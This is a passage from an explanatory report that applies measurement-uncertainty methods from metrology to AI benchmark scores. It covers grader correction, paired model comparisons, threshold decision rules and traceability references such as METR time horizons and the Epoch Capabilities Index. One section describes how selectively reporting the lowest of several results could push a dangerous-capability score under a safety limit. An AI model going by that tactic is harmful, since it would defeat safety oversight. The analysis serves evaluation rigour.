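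Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake and assume that repetition covered an effect when it did not. JCGM says evaluators should ask how far the repeated observations are independent repetitions of the whole procedure. If zeroing an instrument is part of the procedure, the operator should zero it again before every reading. Anand found a similar problem with repeated judgements. The service that passed requests to the judges stored earlier responses, and 99.8 per cent of the repeated judgements were initially identical copies. The response identifiers revealed the copying. Otherwise, the judges would have appeared perfectly consistent, with a residual variance of zero.

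Correlation is easy to miss because it doesn't appear in a budget for a single score. Suppose the same judge, with the same error rates, marks two models whose corrected scores differ by 4 points. If the evaluator treats the two grader corrections as independent, they contribute 2.3 points to the uncertainty of the difference. But the difference between the corrected scores is

p₁ − p₂ = (q₁ − q₂) / (Se + Sp − 1)

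so an error in Se or Sp only stretches or shrinks the gap slightly. The correct contribution is about 0.16 points. JCGM recommends this approach as an alternative to calculating covariances: write the shared quantity into the equation explicitly, so that the remaining inputs are independent. It works here only if the judge really has the same error rates for both models.

When an evaluator averages scores instead of subtracting them, a shared error does not cancel. If one judge marks two benchmarks with similar pass rates and the same error rates, the grader's contribution to the average's uncertainty stays at about 1.65 points, whereas treating the two corrections as independent would give 1.2. Adding judges also helps less if they resemble one another. In Anand's test with five open-weight judges, judges from different model families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same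 family, after adjusting for how each judge used the scale. Setting K to 5 in the formula for five judges from one developer therefore overstates how much independent information they provide.

### Small or hand-picked samples

Dividing a variance by K also assumes that the K judges or scaffolds were drawn at random from the population the claim covers. Evaluators usually choose them because they are popular, cheap or good. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* allows models that act as raters to be random or fixed, depending on the claim. If the claim is about any competent judge, the budget should include the variation between judges and state which judges count as competent. Anand notes that no published work states this.

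Sometimes the average over the chosen settings isn't a sensible target. In another of Messing's tests, three judges compared pairs of answers on political subjects. One chose the first answer in 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the settings, another in 22 to 34 per cent, and the third in 55 to 71 per cent. The overall average of 34 per cent describes none of them well. Messing left this test out of the comparison of intervals because the way to deal with the judges' disagreement was to repair the scoring method rather than widen the interval.

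Even a random sample of three gives a poor estimate of a variance. A standard deviation from three values has a relative uncertainty of about 50 per cent. If the values are normally distributed, the 95 per cent interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half the estimate to more than six times it. In Messing's simulations, the estimated prompt variance was nearly right on average with three prompts, but individual pilots can have large errors. His intervals had only 80 to 90 per cent coverage when there were few prompts or judges, and he recommends widening them by simulating results from the fitted model.

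The choice of judges for a pilot can change the result just as much. Messing repeated an analysis with three different panels of three judges. The item-by-judge interaction accounted for 24 per cent of the variance with the original panel, 28 per cent with three open-weight judges and 61 per cent with three leading commercial models.

JCGM's method allows for small samples through degrees of freedom, which for a simple standard deviation are the number of values minus one. The effective degrees of freedom of the combined result are

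ν_eff = u_c⁴ / Σ (uᵢ⁴/νᵢ)

where uᵢ is the contribution of line i and νᵢ its degrees of freedom. Suppose the 3.5 points for scaffolds in the example had come from only three scaffolds, with two degrees of freedom, and the other lines were well established. The combined result for B would then have about six effective degrees of freedom. The coverage factor for 95 per cent would rise from 2 to 2.45, and the expanded uncertainty from 9.4 to 11.5 points. An evaluator can avoid much of this penalty by borrowing a variance from a larger earlier study, provided that its prompts or scaffolds are similar.

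### Intervals near 0 or 100 per cent

Adding and subtracting the same number of points works for scores around 70 per cent but can give impossible values near the ends of the scale. A result of 96 per cent with a standard uncertainty of 3 points would have an interval of 90 to 102 per cent. The grader correction can also produce an impossible estimate. If the judge in the example had passed 97 per cent of the outputs, the corrected accuracy would be 102 per cent, because the judge's estimated sensitivity is only 95 per cent. Cutting the interval off at 100 per cent removes the impossible values but does not correct the lower end.

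One remedy is to calculate the interval for the log-odds, L = ln(p/(1 − p)), and convert the limits back. The standard uncertainty of L is approximately

u(L) = u(p) / (p(1 − p))

For 96 per cent with a standard uncertainty of 3 points, L is 3.18 and u(L) is 0.78. The interval at k = 2 converts back to 83 to 99 per cent, which extends much further below the estimate than above it. For A, the same calculation gives 63.9 to 76.5 per cent instead of 64.3 to 76.9, a difference too small to matter.

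The conversion is an approximation, and it becomes unreliable when u(L) is large or the estimate is exactly 0 or 100 per cent. The Monte Carlo method is safer then. The evaluator draws the pass rate and the grader's error rates from distributions that stay between 0 and 1, applies the correction to each draw, excludes combinations that give an impossible accuracy, and reports the range of the middle 95 per cent of the results.

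## Using and checking a stated uncertainty

The completed budget covers the uncertainty in one model's score. Most readers want to use such a score to make a decision, such as choosing between two models or checking whether a model exceeds a limit, and each use needs its own calculation.

### Comparing two models

Suppose the evaluator gives a second model the same 400 items, with the same prompt, scaffold and judge, and again runs each item five times. The judge passes 1,502 of the 2,000 outputs. Corrected for the judge's error rates, the second model's accuracy is 76.6 per cent, 6.0 points above the first model's. Each result for measurand A has an expanded uncertainty of about 6.3 points, so the two intervals overlap widely. This overlap is a poor test of whether the models differ in accuracy, because the two scores share many of their errors. For example, if the 400 items happen to be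 easy, they are probably easy for both models.

In a paired comparison, the evaluator calculates the difference dᵢ between the two models' pass rates on each item. The average difference d̄ has the variance

u²(d̄) = Σᵢ (dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1))

In terms of the variance components, this estimates

u²(d̄) = (σ_b1² + σ_b2² − 2ρσ_b1σ_b2)/n + (σ_w1² + σ_w2²)/(nR)

where ρ is now the correlation between the two models' chances of passing the same item. The variation between runs does not cancel, because one model's lucky runs have nothing to do with the other's. If both models have the variances from the example and ρ is 0.7, the standard uncertainty of the difference is 1.7 points. With separate sets of items it would be 2.7. Dividing by the judge's J of 0.85 raises the paired figure to 1.9 points of accuracy.

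The effect of a prompt also cancels if it lowers both scores equally, but any part of the effect that favors one model remains in the difference. Suppose this model-specific part has a standard deviation of 1.0 point, out of the 1.5 points in the budget. The table gives the contributions to the uncertainty of the difference, in percentage points.

| Component | All errors treated as independent | Paired, tested scaffold | Paired, across scaffolds |
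|---|---|---|---|
| Items and runs | 3.2 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Grader's error rates | 2.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Choice of prompt | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Model-by-scaffold interaction | – | – | 4.9 |
| Combined | 4.5 | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| Expanded, k = 2 | 8.9 | 4.8 | 11.0 |

In the tested scaffold, the difference is 6.0 ± 4.8 points, so the second model is very probably better. Across comparable scaffolds, the difference is 6.0 ± 11.0 points, so the first model could easily be better in another scaffold. The interaction entry comes from Messing's estimate of 3.5 points for each model.

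The grader's small contribution depends on the judge making mistakes at the same rates for both models. In the example, all the expert labels came from the first model's outputs. If the judge's specificity for the second model could differ from the measured 0.90 with a standard uncertainty of 5 points, that adds a 1.4-point term to the uncertainty and widens the result to 6.0 ± 5.6. Having experts label some of the second model's outputs would reduce this term, but running more items would leave it unchanged.

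### Decisions at a threshold

Suppose the benchmark items test a dangerous skill, and a developer's safety policy requires extra safeguards for any model with an accuracy above 75 per cent. Manufacturers and inspectors routinely work with such limits. In its 2012 guide to conformity assessment, JCGM calls them tolerance limits and asks for a decision rule, which is a documented rule for taking measurement uncertainty into account when accepting or rejecting an inspected item. Accepting a model means treating its accuracy as below the limit.

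If the distribution is roughly normal, the probability that the true value exceeds a limit T is

P = 1 − Φ((T − y)/u)

where y is the estimate, u its standard uncertainty and Φ the cumulative normal distribution.

| Measurand | Estimate | Standard uncertainty | Probability of exceeding 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, tested scaffold | 70.6% | 3.2 points | 8% |
| B, comparable scaffolds | 70.6% | 4.7 points | 17% |
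| C, best elicitation | 75.6% | 4.3 points | 55% |

All three probabilities come from the same 2,000 marks, but the figure for C also depends on the judgement that better elicitation could add between 0 and 10 points. The normal approximation makes little difference to this figure, since a calculation that keeps the uniform distribution also gives 55 per cent. The upper limit matters more, because raising it to 20 points would increase the probability to about 80 per cent.

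The simplest decision rule, simple acceptance, compares the estimate with the limit and ignores the uncertainty. It would accept the model on A or B and reject it on C. The chance of a wrong decision under this rule approaches 50 per cent when the estimate is very close to the limit. JCGM notes that people who use simple acceptance therefore usually also limit the uncertainty. In one example from legal metrology, the expanded uncertainty may be at most a third of the instrument's maximum permitted error. An appendix to *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), published by the UK's accreditation body, UKAS, explains why simple acceptance criteria alone do not make a valid decision rule.

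Guarded acceptance moves the acceptance limit inside the tolerance limit by a margin w, the guard band. A common choice is w = U, the expanded uncertainty at k = 2, which keeps the probability of wrongly accepting any particular item at or below 2.3 per cent. The model would then need an estimate below 68.7 per cent for A, 65.6 per cent for B and 66.4 per cent for C, and it fails all three tests.

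Guarded rejection puts the guard band on the other side of the limit, for cases where someone wants clear evidence before acting against a person or product. JCGM's example is a police radar with a relative standard uncertainty of 2 per cent. To be 99.9 per cent sure that a driver has broken a limit of 100 km/h, the police should issue a ticket only for readings of about 107 km/h or more. A policy that required such strong evidence before imposing safeguards would not require them for this model, even on C.

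Reducing the uncertainty narrows the guard band. For A, doubling the items to 800 and the expert labels to 600, and using a different prompt for each of the five runs, would reduce the expanded uncertainty from 6.3 to 4.2 points. The acceptance limit would rise to 70.8 per cent, so the model would just pass if its estimate stayed at 70.6 per cent.

### Which error costs more

A wrong acceptance and a wrong rejection usually harm different people. JCGM calls the probability of a wrong acceptance the consumer's risk, because the buyer ends up with the faulty product, and the probability of a wrong rejection the producer's risk. Moving the acceptance limit reduces one risk and increases the other. JCGM leaves the choice of limits to business or policy because it depends on the consequences of each mistake.

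If those consequences have comparable costs, a simple calculation gives the rule. Let c_miss be the cost of leaving out safeguards that the model needed, and c_extra the cost of imposing safeguards that it didn't need. Imposing them has the lower expected cost whenever

P > c_extra / (c_extra + c_miss)

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should apply safeguards at any probability above 9 per cent. The probability on A is 8 per cent, just below that threshold, so the developer would apply safeguards based on B but not on A. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the threshold falls to 5 per cent and the developer should apply safeguards in both cases.

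In most safety decisions about dangerous skills, missing a hazard is probably worse than adding an unnecessary safeguard, and a miss may be impossible to reverse if the developer has already published the model's weights. The choice of measurand matters at least as much as how much worse one error is than the other. A policy meant to protect against determined misusers concerns C, and at 55 per cent the safeguards are worthwhile even if a miss is no worse than an unnecessary safeguard. Even a strict guard band on A would leave the elicitation shortfall out of the decision.

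For a useful skill, by contrast, the concern is overestimation. A hospital that requires at least 75 per cent accuracy from a model would ask for an estimate of at least 81.3 per cent on A if it used a guard band of U. It should not add the gain from an ideal set-up that its staff will not build.

Strict rules also reject some good items, and they reject more when more items lie near the limit. In another of JCGM's examples, 10 of every 100 resistors a factory makes are outside the permitted range. Inspection with a narrow guard band accepts 84 of the 100, only one of which is faulty, but 7 of the 16 it rejects are good. A developer who repeatedly trained models to finish just under a capability limit would put most of them where a measurement is least able to show which side of the limit they are on.

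### Reporting the best of several attempts

These calculations assume that the evaluator reports whatever result the test gives. A developer who tests several versions and publishes only the best score benefits from luck as well as quality. If K versions are equally good and their scores vary independently with standard deviation σ, the highest score will on average exceed the true value by

expected gain = E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)] × σ

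where the Z's are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The multiplier is 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten and 2.0 for 27.

The figure of 27 comes from Chatbot Arena. Singh and colleagues reported in 2025 that Meta tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 there before launch and published only the top scorer's result. Messing estimated the gain from such a selection in Elo points, the leaderboard's rating scale. A model with a 56-point lead over another wins about 58 per cent of their matches.

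| Who judges the matches | Gain in a sample of 4,676 matches | Projected gain with 3,464 votes per model |
|---|---|---|
| Human voters | 45 | 10 |
| One language model, one prompt | 56 | 41 |
| Three language models, five prompts | 32 | 7 |

In the sample, the typical model had 163 matches, so chance in the choice of matches and voters was the largest source of uncertainty. The second column uses the median number of votes that models have at launch on the live leaderboard. With more votes, the figure for human voters falls to 10 points, a lead that corresponds to winning 51 per cent of matches. The figure for a single judge with a single prompt falls much less, because a variant that suits that judge keeps its advantage in every match. The 56-point figure describes a small test with an automated judge, so 10 points is the better estimate for the live leaderboard, which uses human voters.

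The formula also assumes that the variants are equally good. Real variants differ, and picking a better one is legitimate. If their true quality varies with standard deviation τ, the winner's score overstates its own quality by

E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)] × σ² / √(σ² + τ²)

When τ equals σ, this is about 70 per cent of the gain for equally good variants. A fresh test of the winner removes the bias, as it does with tuned prompts.

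Selective reporting can also make a guard band ineffective. Suppose the developer in the example wants to stay below the 75 per cent limit, tries ten prompts with five runs each, and reports only the lowest result. Prompts contribute a standard deviation of 1.5 points and runs 0.75, so the lowest result will on average be 1.54 × √(1.5² + 0.75²), or 2.6 points, too low. The developer would then report an accuracy of about 68.0 per cent instead of 70.6, and so fall below the guarded acceptance limit of 68.7. A reader could not detect this from the uncertainty budget unless the developer also reported the other nine results.

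### What evaluators report now

Many published scores have no stated uncertainty to check. Messing surveyed ten benchmarks and found none that separated the variance due to prompts, temperature or their interactions. Scores on SWE-bench and Tau-bench, a test of customer service agents, have no interval. The uncertainties stated for AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena include the sampling of items. MLE-bench and PaperBench, which test agents on machine-learning work, report only the variation between repeated runs, as do the testing firm Vals.ai and the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard.

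Developers' own documents can have the same limitation. According to Messing, OpenAI calculated the intervals in its August 2025 system card for GPT-5 by resampling the model's attempts at each problem, and acknowledged that this can lead to "overly tight confidence intervals". Such an interval suits benchmark accuracy but is too narrow for generalized accuracy.

NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) charts success rates on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working attack. The caption identifies the error bars as 95 per cent confidence intervals but does not name the sources of variation they cover. Readers comparing the models in the chart need to know whether the bars include variation from the choice of vulnerabilities.

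The width of an interval often gives a clue. In the invented example, five different intervals at k = 2 are all arithmetically correct for some assumption:

| Reported result, in per cent | Variation included |
|---|---|
| 70 ± 1.3 | Repeated runs of the same 400 items |
| 70 ± 2.0 | Runs and items, with 2,000 marks wrongly treated as independent |
| 70 ± 3.8 | Runs and items |
| 70.6 ± 6.3 | Runs, items, grader and prompt |
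| 70.6 ± 9.4 | Runs, items, grader, prompt and scaffold |

A reader who knows the number of items can check a real score in a similar way. For the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, the standard uncertainty from the choice of tasks was estimated earlier at 3.8 points, which gives ±7.6 points at k = 2. A much narrower interval almost certainly includes only the variation between repeated runs.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected 730 recommendations from 52 studies of AI evaluation and found agreement that communication and reporting are weak. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) includes uncertainty quantification in its checklist for safety benchmarks. The benchmark in its worked example documents its coverage well but has gaps in quantifying uncertainty. The checklist also advises evaluators to report an "observed rate" and to keep the word "probability" for estimates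 calibrated against real-world frequencies. For instance, a model that gives harmful answers to 2 per cent of deliberately provocative prompts does not necessarily have a 2 per cent chance of causing harm in ordinary use.

### What the guidance asks for

NIST AI 800-2 is a set of voluntary practices for testing language models and agents on automated benchmarks. NIST presented the initial public draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026 and accepted comments until 31 March. In early December 2026, NIST's news list for the responsible centre included no final version.

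The draft's advice on uncertainty draws on NIST Technical Note 1900, the institute's guide to evaluating measurement uncertainty, according to Princeton University's comment. The draft identifies two sources of uncertainty that add together: randomness in the model's answers and the hypothetical sampling of test items. In the invented example, they account for half of the variance of A but less than a quarter of the variance of B. The draft also suggests that evaluators qualify their claims and consider publishing results for each item so that outsiders can calculate paired differences.

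The Princeton researchers want those qualifications to go further. They point out that an agent with a 70 per cent success rate may fail the same tasks every time or different ones each time. Its owner can keep the first kind of agent away from the tasks it fails, but can't predict when the second kind will fail. The researchers also ask for reports on how severe the failures are, because a few disastrous ones can matter more than many harmless ones. An uncertainty budget for the average pass rate doesn't show how consistent or how severe the failures are.

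The best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science covers choosing and running evaluations. Interpreting results is outside its scope, but it recommends considering statistical power, the chance that a test detects a difference of a given size. The evaluator would need about 1,300 items for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 3-point difference between the two models in the example at the usual 5 per cent significance level, even ignoring uncertainty from prompts and grader errors.

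The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, applies more directly to safety decisions. According to the network's document, Appendix 3 of the Code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity (whether results carry over from the test to real conditions) and reproducibility. The Code also requires signatories to include a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and lists insufficient elicitation among the uncertainties the margin should cover. This margin has the same purpose as a guard band, and developers could use an uncertainty budget to justify its size.

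Testing and calibration laboratories in other fields have stricter obligations. Their international standard, ISO/IEC 17025, requires them to identify the contributions to measurement uncertainty and account for all significant ones, including those from sampling. If a test method rules out a rigorous evaluation, the laboratory must still estimate the uncertainty from theory or practical experience. A laboratory that declares a product to be within a limit must also document its decision rule, which the standard defines as a rule for how "measurement uncertainty is accounted for when stating conformity with a specified requirement" (quoted in *Decision Rule Guidance*, 2024).

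An evaluator could meet the uncertainty clause with a budget like the one in the example, including its Type B entries. A lack of published detail is often the harder problem. NIST observes that many AI evaluations do not state precisely what they measured. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* proposes a standard record, an evaluation pipeline card, for each scored task. The card would identify the benchmark, task, metric and pipeline version, so that people compare two results only if their specifications are compatible. Each evaluation run would have a separate record of the model details, date and scores.

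### Questions to ask about a reported score

- What exactly is the measurand: these items or similar ones, this scaffold or any reasonable one, typical performance or the best achievable?
- Which sources of variation does the interval include, and how many items, runs, prompts and judges is it based on?
- How often does the grader make mistakes on this model's outputs, and did anyone correct the score for them?
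- Which errors can only push the score in one direction, and does the report correct for them or state a limit?
- If the claim is that one model beats another, did both face the same items and settings, and is there an uncertainty for the difference itself?
- If the score decides whether a model passes a limit, who chose the decision rule, and did they choose it before seeing the result?
- How many versions, prompts or scaffolds did the developer try, and what were the other results?

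## What could serve as the reference for a traceability chain

Two evaluators may each publish a full uncertainty budget and still be unable to compare their scores, because one may have written harder items. Laboratories that measure mass can compare their results because they trace them to the kilogram. Model accuracy has no equivalent unit, so a traceability chain for benchmark scores would have to end at a different kind of reference.

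### References outside the SI

In JCGM's vocabulary, the reference can be the definition of a unit through its practical realization (as with the kilogram), a measurement standard, or a measurement procedure. The procedure has to include the unit unless the quantity is ordinal, meaning that its values have an order but the differences between them have no fixed meaning. The chain also needs a calibration hierarchy, a sequence of calibrations in which each depends on the result of the one above it.

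Rockwell hardness is an ordinal quantity whose chain ends at a procedure. On the C scale, which engineers use for hard steel, a machine presses a diamond cone into the metal with a force of about 98 newtons, raises the force to 1,471 newtons and then returns to 98. If the cone now sits h millimetres deeper than at the start,

hardness = 100 − h/0.002

so an extra depth of 0.08 mm gives a hardness of 60. Force and depth are traceable to the SI, the International System of Units, but the shape of the cone, the forces and the holding times are conventions. National institutes follow the agreed procedure closely and certify steel blocks, and a factory uses such blocks to check its own machine.

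The international standard ISO 17511 describes several kinds of end point for traceability chains in medical laboratories. Laboratories can trace glucose results to the SI because chemists can weigh out pure glucose. The measured activity of an enzyme depends on the temperature and the chemicals in the test, so the top of the chain is a reference procedure that fixes both. For complicated substances such as antibodies, the World Health Organization (WHO) keeps batches of a reference material and assigns them a value in international units. Its first standard for antibodies against the COVID-19 virus was pooled plasma from people who had recovered. WHO set the content of each ampoule at 250 units by convention, so that value had no uncertainty of its own. When a batch runs low, laboratories compare its replacement with the old material, which adds uncertainty.

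*Modelling Metrological Traceability* (2025), a paper from New Zealand's national measurement laboratory, shows how a reference enters later results. The operator of a balance reads x_cal for a standard with the certified mass m_std and then x for an unknown object. The object's mass is

M = x − (x_cal − m_std) − e_std + e_cal − e_x

The bracket corrects for the balance's offset. The e's are the unknown errors in the certified mass, the calibration reading and the final reading. An error in the standard therefore passes into every later result. The equation also applies to a benchmark if x is the score of a new model, x_cal the score of a reference model on the same set-up, and m_std the reference model's certified accuracy. Using it this way requires the set-up to shift both models' scores equally, which is much less certain for AI models than for masses.

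### A secret master set

An institute could keep a large set of items secret and treat accuracy on that set as the reference. The closest existing programme is NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). NIST (2026) published its road map on 24 July. Data providers submit datasets that nobody else can access, each with a task, and developers submit models. NIST runs the tests as a neutral party, so the items cannot leak into training data, and publishes each score with a measure of uncertainty. It plans to expand the programme in four phases, eventually to hundreds of tasks and datasets.

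AITE started with three image analysis tests. NIST's *AITE Overview* gives the number of trials in each, and NIST's *AITE Test Results* gives the first scores, from one example model. Lower scores are better.

| Test | Trials | Measure | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing the state of quantum dots, tiny devices that trap electrons | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) |
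| Checking reported variants in human genomes | 10,000 | Average error rate | 0.561 (0.549 to 0.572) |
| Spotting public safety events in video frames | 3,000 | Weighted cost of errors | 0.069 (0.031 to 0.104) |

The average error rate weights false alarms and misses equally, so guessing would give 0.5, and the example model did slightly worse. Sampling error from 10,000 trials would by itself produce an interval of roughly ±0.010. The published interval is about ±0.011, so it probably includes little uncertainty from other sources, such as the effect of the prompt.

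These scores have the documented dataset version, date and uncertainty that a reference needs, but they lack a calibration hierarchy below them. NIST has to test each model itself. For other laboratories to calibrate their own set-ups, NIST would have to send something out, such as a certified subset of the items or a model with a certified score. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google DeepMind describes a pilot of tests in cryptographically secure environments. An institute might be able to use similar technology to let evaluators run secret items without seeing them.

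The uncertainty at the top of such a chain could be very small. If an institute ran a model five times on each of 10,000 master items, and the results varied as in the invented example, the model's accuracy on the master set would have a standard uncertainty of 0.13 points. Estimating that accuracy from a random subset of 1,300 items would raise the uncertainty to 1.0 point.

Each master set would be a reference only for its own kind of task. NIST's *FAQs* about AITE warn users not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks, though some generalization may become possible once the programme has many datasets.

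### A fully specified reference procedure

An institute could also publish a procedure, as is done for Rockwell hardness. The document would fix the items, prompts, scaffold version, resource limits, judge and scoring. The accuracy obtained by following it would be the reference value by definition. An evaluator with a cheaper routine method would run several models through both methods and correct the routine scores by the average difference.

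Chance variation between runs would contribute some uncertainty, 0.64 points for the 400 items in the invented example. Differences between laboratories that follow the same text could add much more, and only a comparison among laboratories would reveal them. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, for example, scores changed by up to 6 points depending on how Anthropic enforced the recommended resources. Version 4.0 has standard limits and is much closer to a full specification.

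A pass rate meets the vocabulary's condition on units because it is a ratio of two counts, so its unit is the number one. As a measure of ability, however, it resembles Rockwell hardness, which is an ordinal scale. A rise from 90 to 95 per cent halves the failures, while a rise from 50 to 55 per cent removes only a tenth of them, and it is not clear which is the larger gain in ability. A traceable pass rate would therefore support claims about which model is better more firmly than claims about how much better it is.

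The main obstacle is agreeing on one procedure, and NIST's recent work encourages variety. The American National Standards Institute reports in *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) that NIST's August draft, AI 200-2, helps organizations build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. Customized tests suit a company's own decisions, but each company's test then has a different measurand. If a common reference procedure existed, companies could calibrate their customized tests against it.

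### Human performance

Human performance is an attractive reference because people understand it without knowing the benchmark. The best-known attempt to use it is METR's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent horizon as the time people need to complete tasks that an AI agent is predicted to complete successfully half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take people two hours, which the agent usually finishes several times faster.

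METR first calibrates the tasks against people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to do each task as quickly as possible. The task's rated time t is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. METR then runs an agent six times on each task and fits the curve

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the chance of success. Setting p to one half gives a horizon of 2^(α/β). For example, if α is 6 and β is 1, the horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes.

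The minutes in this chain are traceable to the second, and their uncertainty hardly matters, since a clock error of one minute over an eight-hour task is 0.2 per cent. The human link is much weaker. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that METR's 228 tasks typically had about four human attempts each, and that 29 per cent of the tasks use a value from an expert because timings were missing or unusable.

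The human uncertainty can be estimated from a remark by one of METR's researchers. In a note on the method's limitations, the researcher writes that using the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean would raise the average times by about 25 per cent (METR, 2026). If the times are log-normally distributed, individual people's times typically differ from the geometric mean by a factor of about two. The mean of four attempts then has a standard uncertainty of a factor of about 1.4.

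Independent errors of this kind mostly cancel over many tasks, and METR found that adding them to the human times hardly changed its results. Errors that all the tasks share do not cancel, just as the error of one standard affected all ten resistors. For example, top engineers would be faster than METR's professionals, and people who already knew the project would be faster than newcomers. Counting failed attempts as evidence that a task takes longer would increase the times. According to METR, such choices could change a horizon by a factor of more than 1.25.

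The choice of tasks adds further uncertainty. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The interval does not account for every choice in the analysis. METR (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight line in log₂ t with a flexible curve, and some estimates for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes moved outside METR's intervals.

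That curve also shows that equal steps in minutes are not equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI systems, so extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On all 12 of their measures, the curve predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than their version of METR's method did, so the flat stretch is probably real for this set of tasks.

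METR's horizons therefore have a properly realized unit but no measurement standard for the human part. To provide one, an institute would have to specify a population of workers, time a documented sample of them, and repeat the timings at intervals. A second institute could then time its own sample on the same tasks. Under JCGM's vocabulary, a comparison between the two standards would count as a calibration if the institutes used it to check and, if necessary, correct the value and uncertainty of one of them.

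The scale also has a limited range. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Few other benchmarks could join the chain, because most have no human completion times. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) checked about fifteen well-known agent benchmarks and found that only GAIA reported a clear time for each difficulty level.

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose a reference that includes everybody. They define the level of an item as

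L = −log_B(p_W)

where p_W is the share of the world's population that would answer it correctly and B is a base that they estimate for each ability. With a base of 10, an item that one person in a hundred can solve is at level 2. They start from the results of school tests such as PISA and other public tests. A language model then receives the item, the success rate and a description of the people who took the test, and estimates the success rate for the whole world.

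This would give items from different tests a common scale, and the researchers rightly point out that many physical scales also began as conventions. But the only link between the sample and the world population is the language model's estimate, which is a prediction. The researchers checked the method by predicting a whole test population from some of its subgroups, and they reported small errors for the best versions. The final step can't be checked this way because no test has been given to a representative sample of humanity. If the estimated share is wrong by a factor of two, the level shifts by 0.3 at base 10, and the error carries over to every AI score that relies on the item. An evaluator could enter this uncertainty in a budget as a Type B component, but any figure for it would be hard to defend.

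### A common scale fitted across benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, needs no human data. It combines published scores from many benchmarks into one scale. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who assume that the score of model m on benchmark b is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is how sharply the benchmark separates models. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. The original study fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. The models that benchmarks have in common are enough to connect them.

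The scores alone do not determine the scale. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving every α_b. Someone therefore has to fix two points, as Celsius's scale fixed the freezing and boiling points of water. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which makes the conversion

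ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)

The two anchor models have no uncertainty by definition, like WHO's first ampoules. Epoch AI gives every other model a 90 per cent interval for its position relative to them. Uncertainty about the anchors still affects every other model's position. Suppose new benchmark results widened the estimated gap between the anchors by 10 per cent and left the other models' distances from Sonnet unchanged. A model at 170 would fall to 166.4 without any new result of its own. A traceable ECI value would therefore need the date of the fit, just as a mass certificate needs a date.

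The calculation has no calibration hierarchy, because a single fit estimates benchmark difficulty and model capability together, and each estimate depends on the other. The closest parallel in metrology is the consensus value of the kilogram, which also combines results from laboratories of equal rank. But those laboratories are all trying to realize the same independent definition, and general capability has no such definition.

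Some evidence supports using a single scale. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, and 0.79 within a category. But a single number misses some differences between models. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test with images. The data also include scores that other groups obtained with different scaffolds. Epoch AI's model estimates the noise in each benchmark, but it cannot detect an advantage that one developer's models have on most benchmarks.

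According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the scale is linear, so a gain of 10 points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it. In the formula, a 10-point gain multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor at every level, about 2.2 for a benchmark with a slope of 0.08 and 8.2 for one with a slope of 0.21. This follows from the choice of curve, and a different curve would space the same models differently. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes the same objection and compares the index to IQ, where 15 points need not represent the same increase in intelligence everywhere on the scale.

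Ho and colleagues also tried to convert capability into METR's minutes. They fitted the formula

time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

to about 60 per cent of the models with known horizons and checked it on the rest. Capability explained 85 per cent of the variance in the logarithm of the horizon. The formula is useful for interpreting the scale, but it does not make the index traceable to the second, because it relies on the same human timings.

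The two scales may measure much the same thing. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it to minutes, the rescaled values nearly matched METR's horizons. They suggest that METR's method may inadvertently estimate a general ability, which its chart then shows in minutes.

### Models with frozen weights

Laboratories regularly measure a stable object, called a check standard, to see whether their equipment has changed. A model with downloadable weights could serve this purpose for a benchmark. A metal weight can wear down or collect dirt, but copies of the model file are identical, and anyone can verify a copy by calculating its checksum, a short code that changes if any part of the file does.

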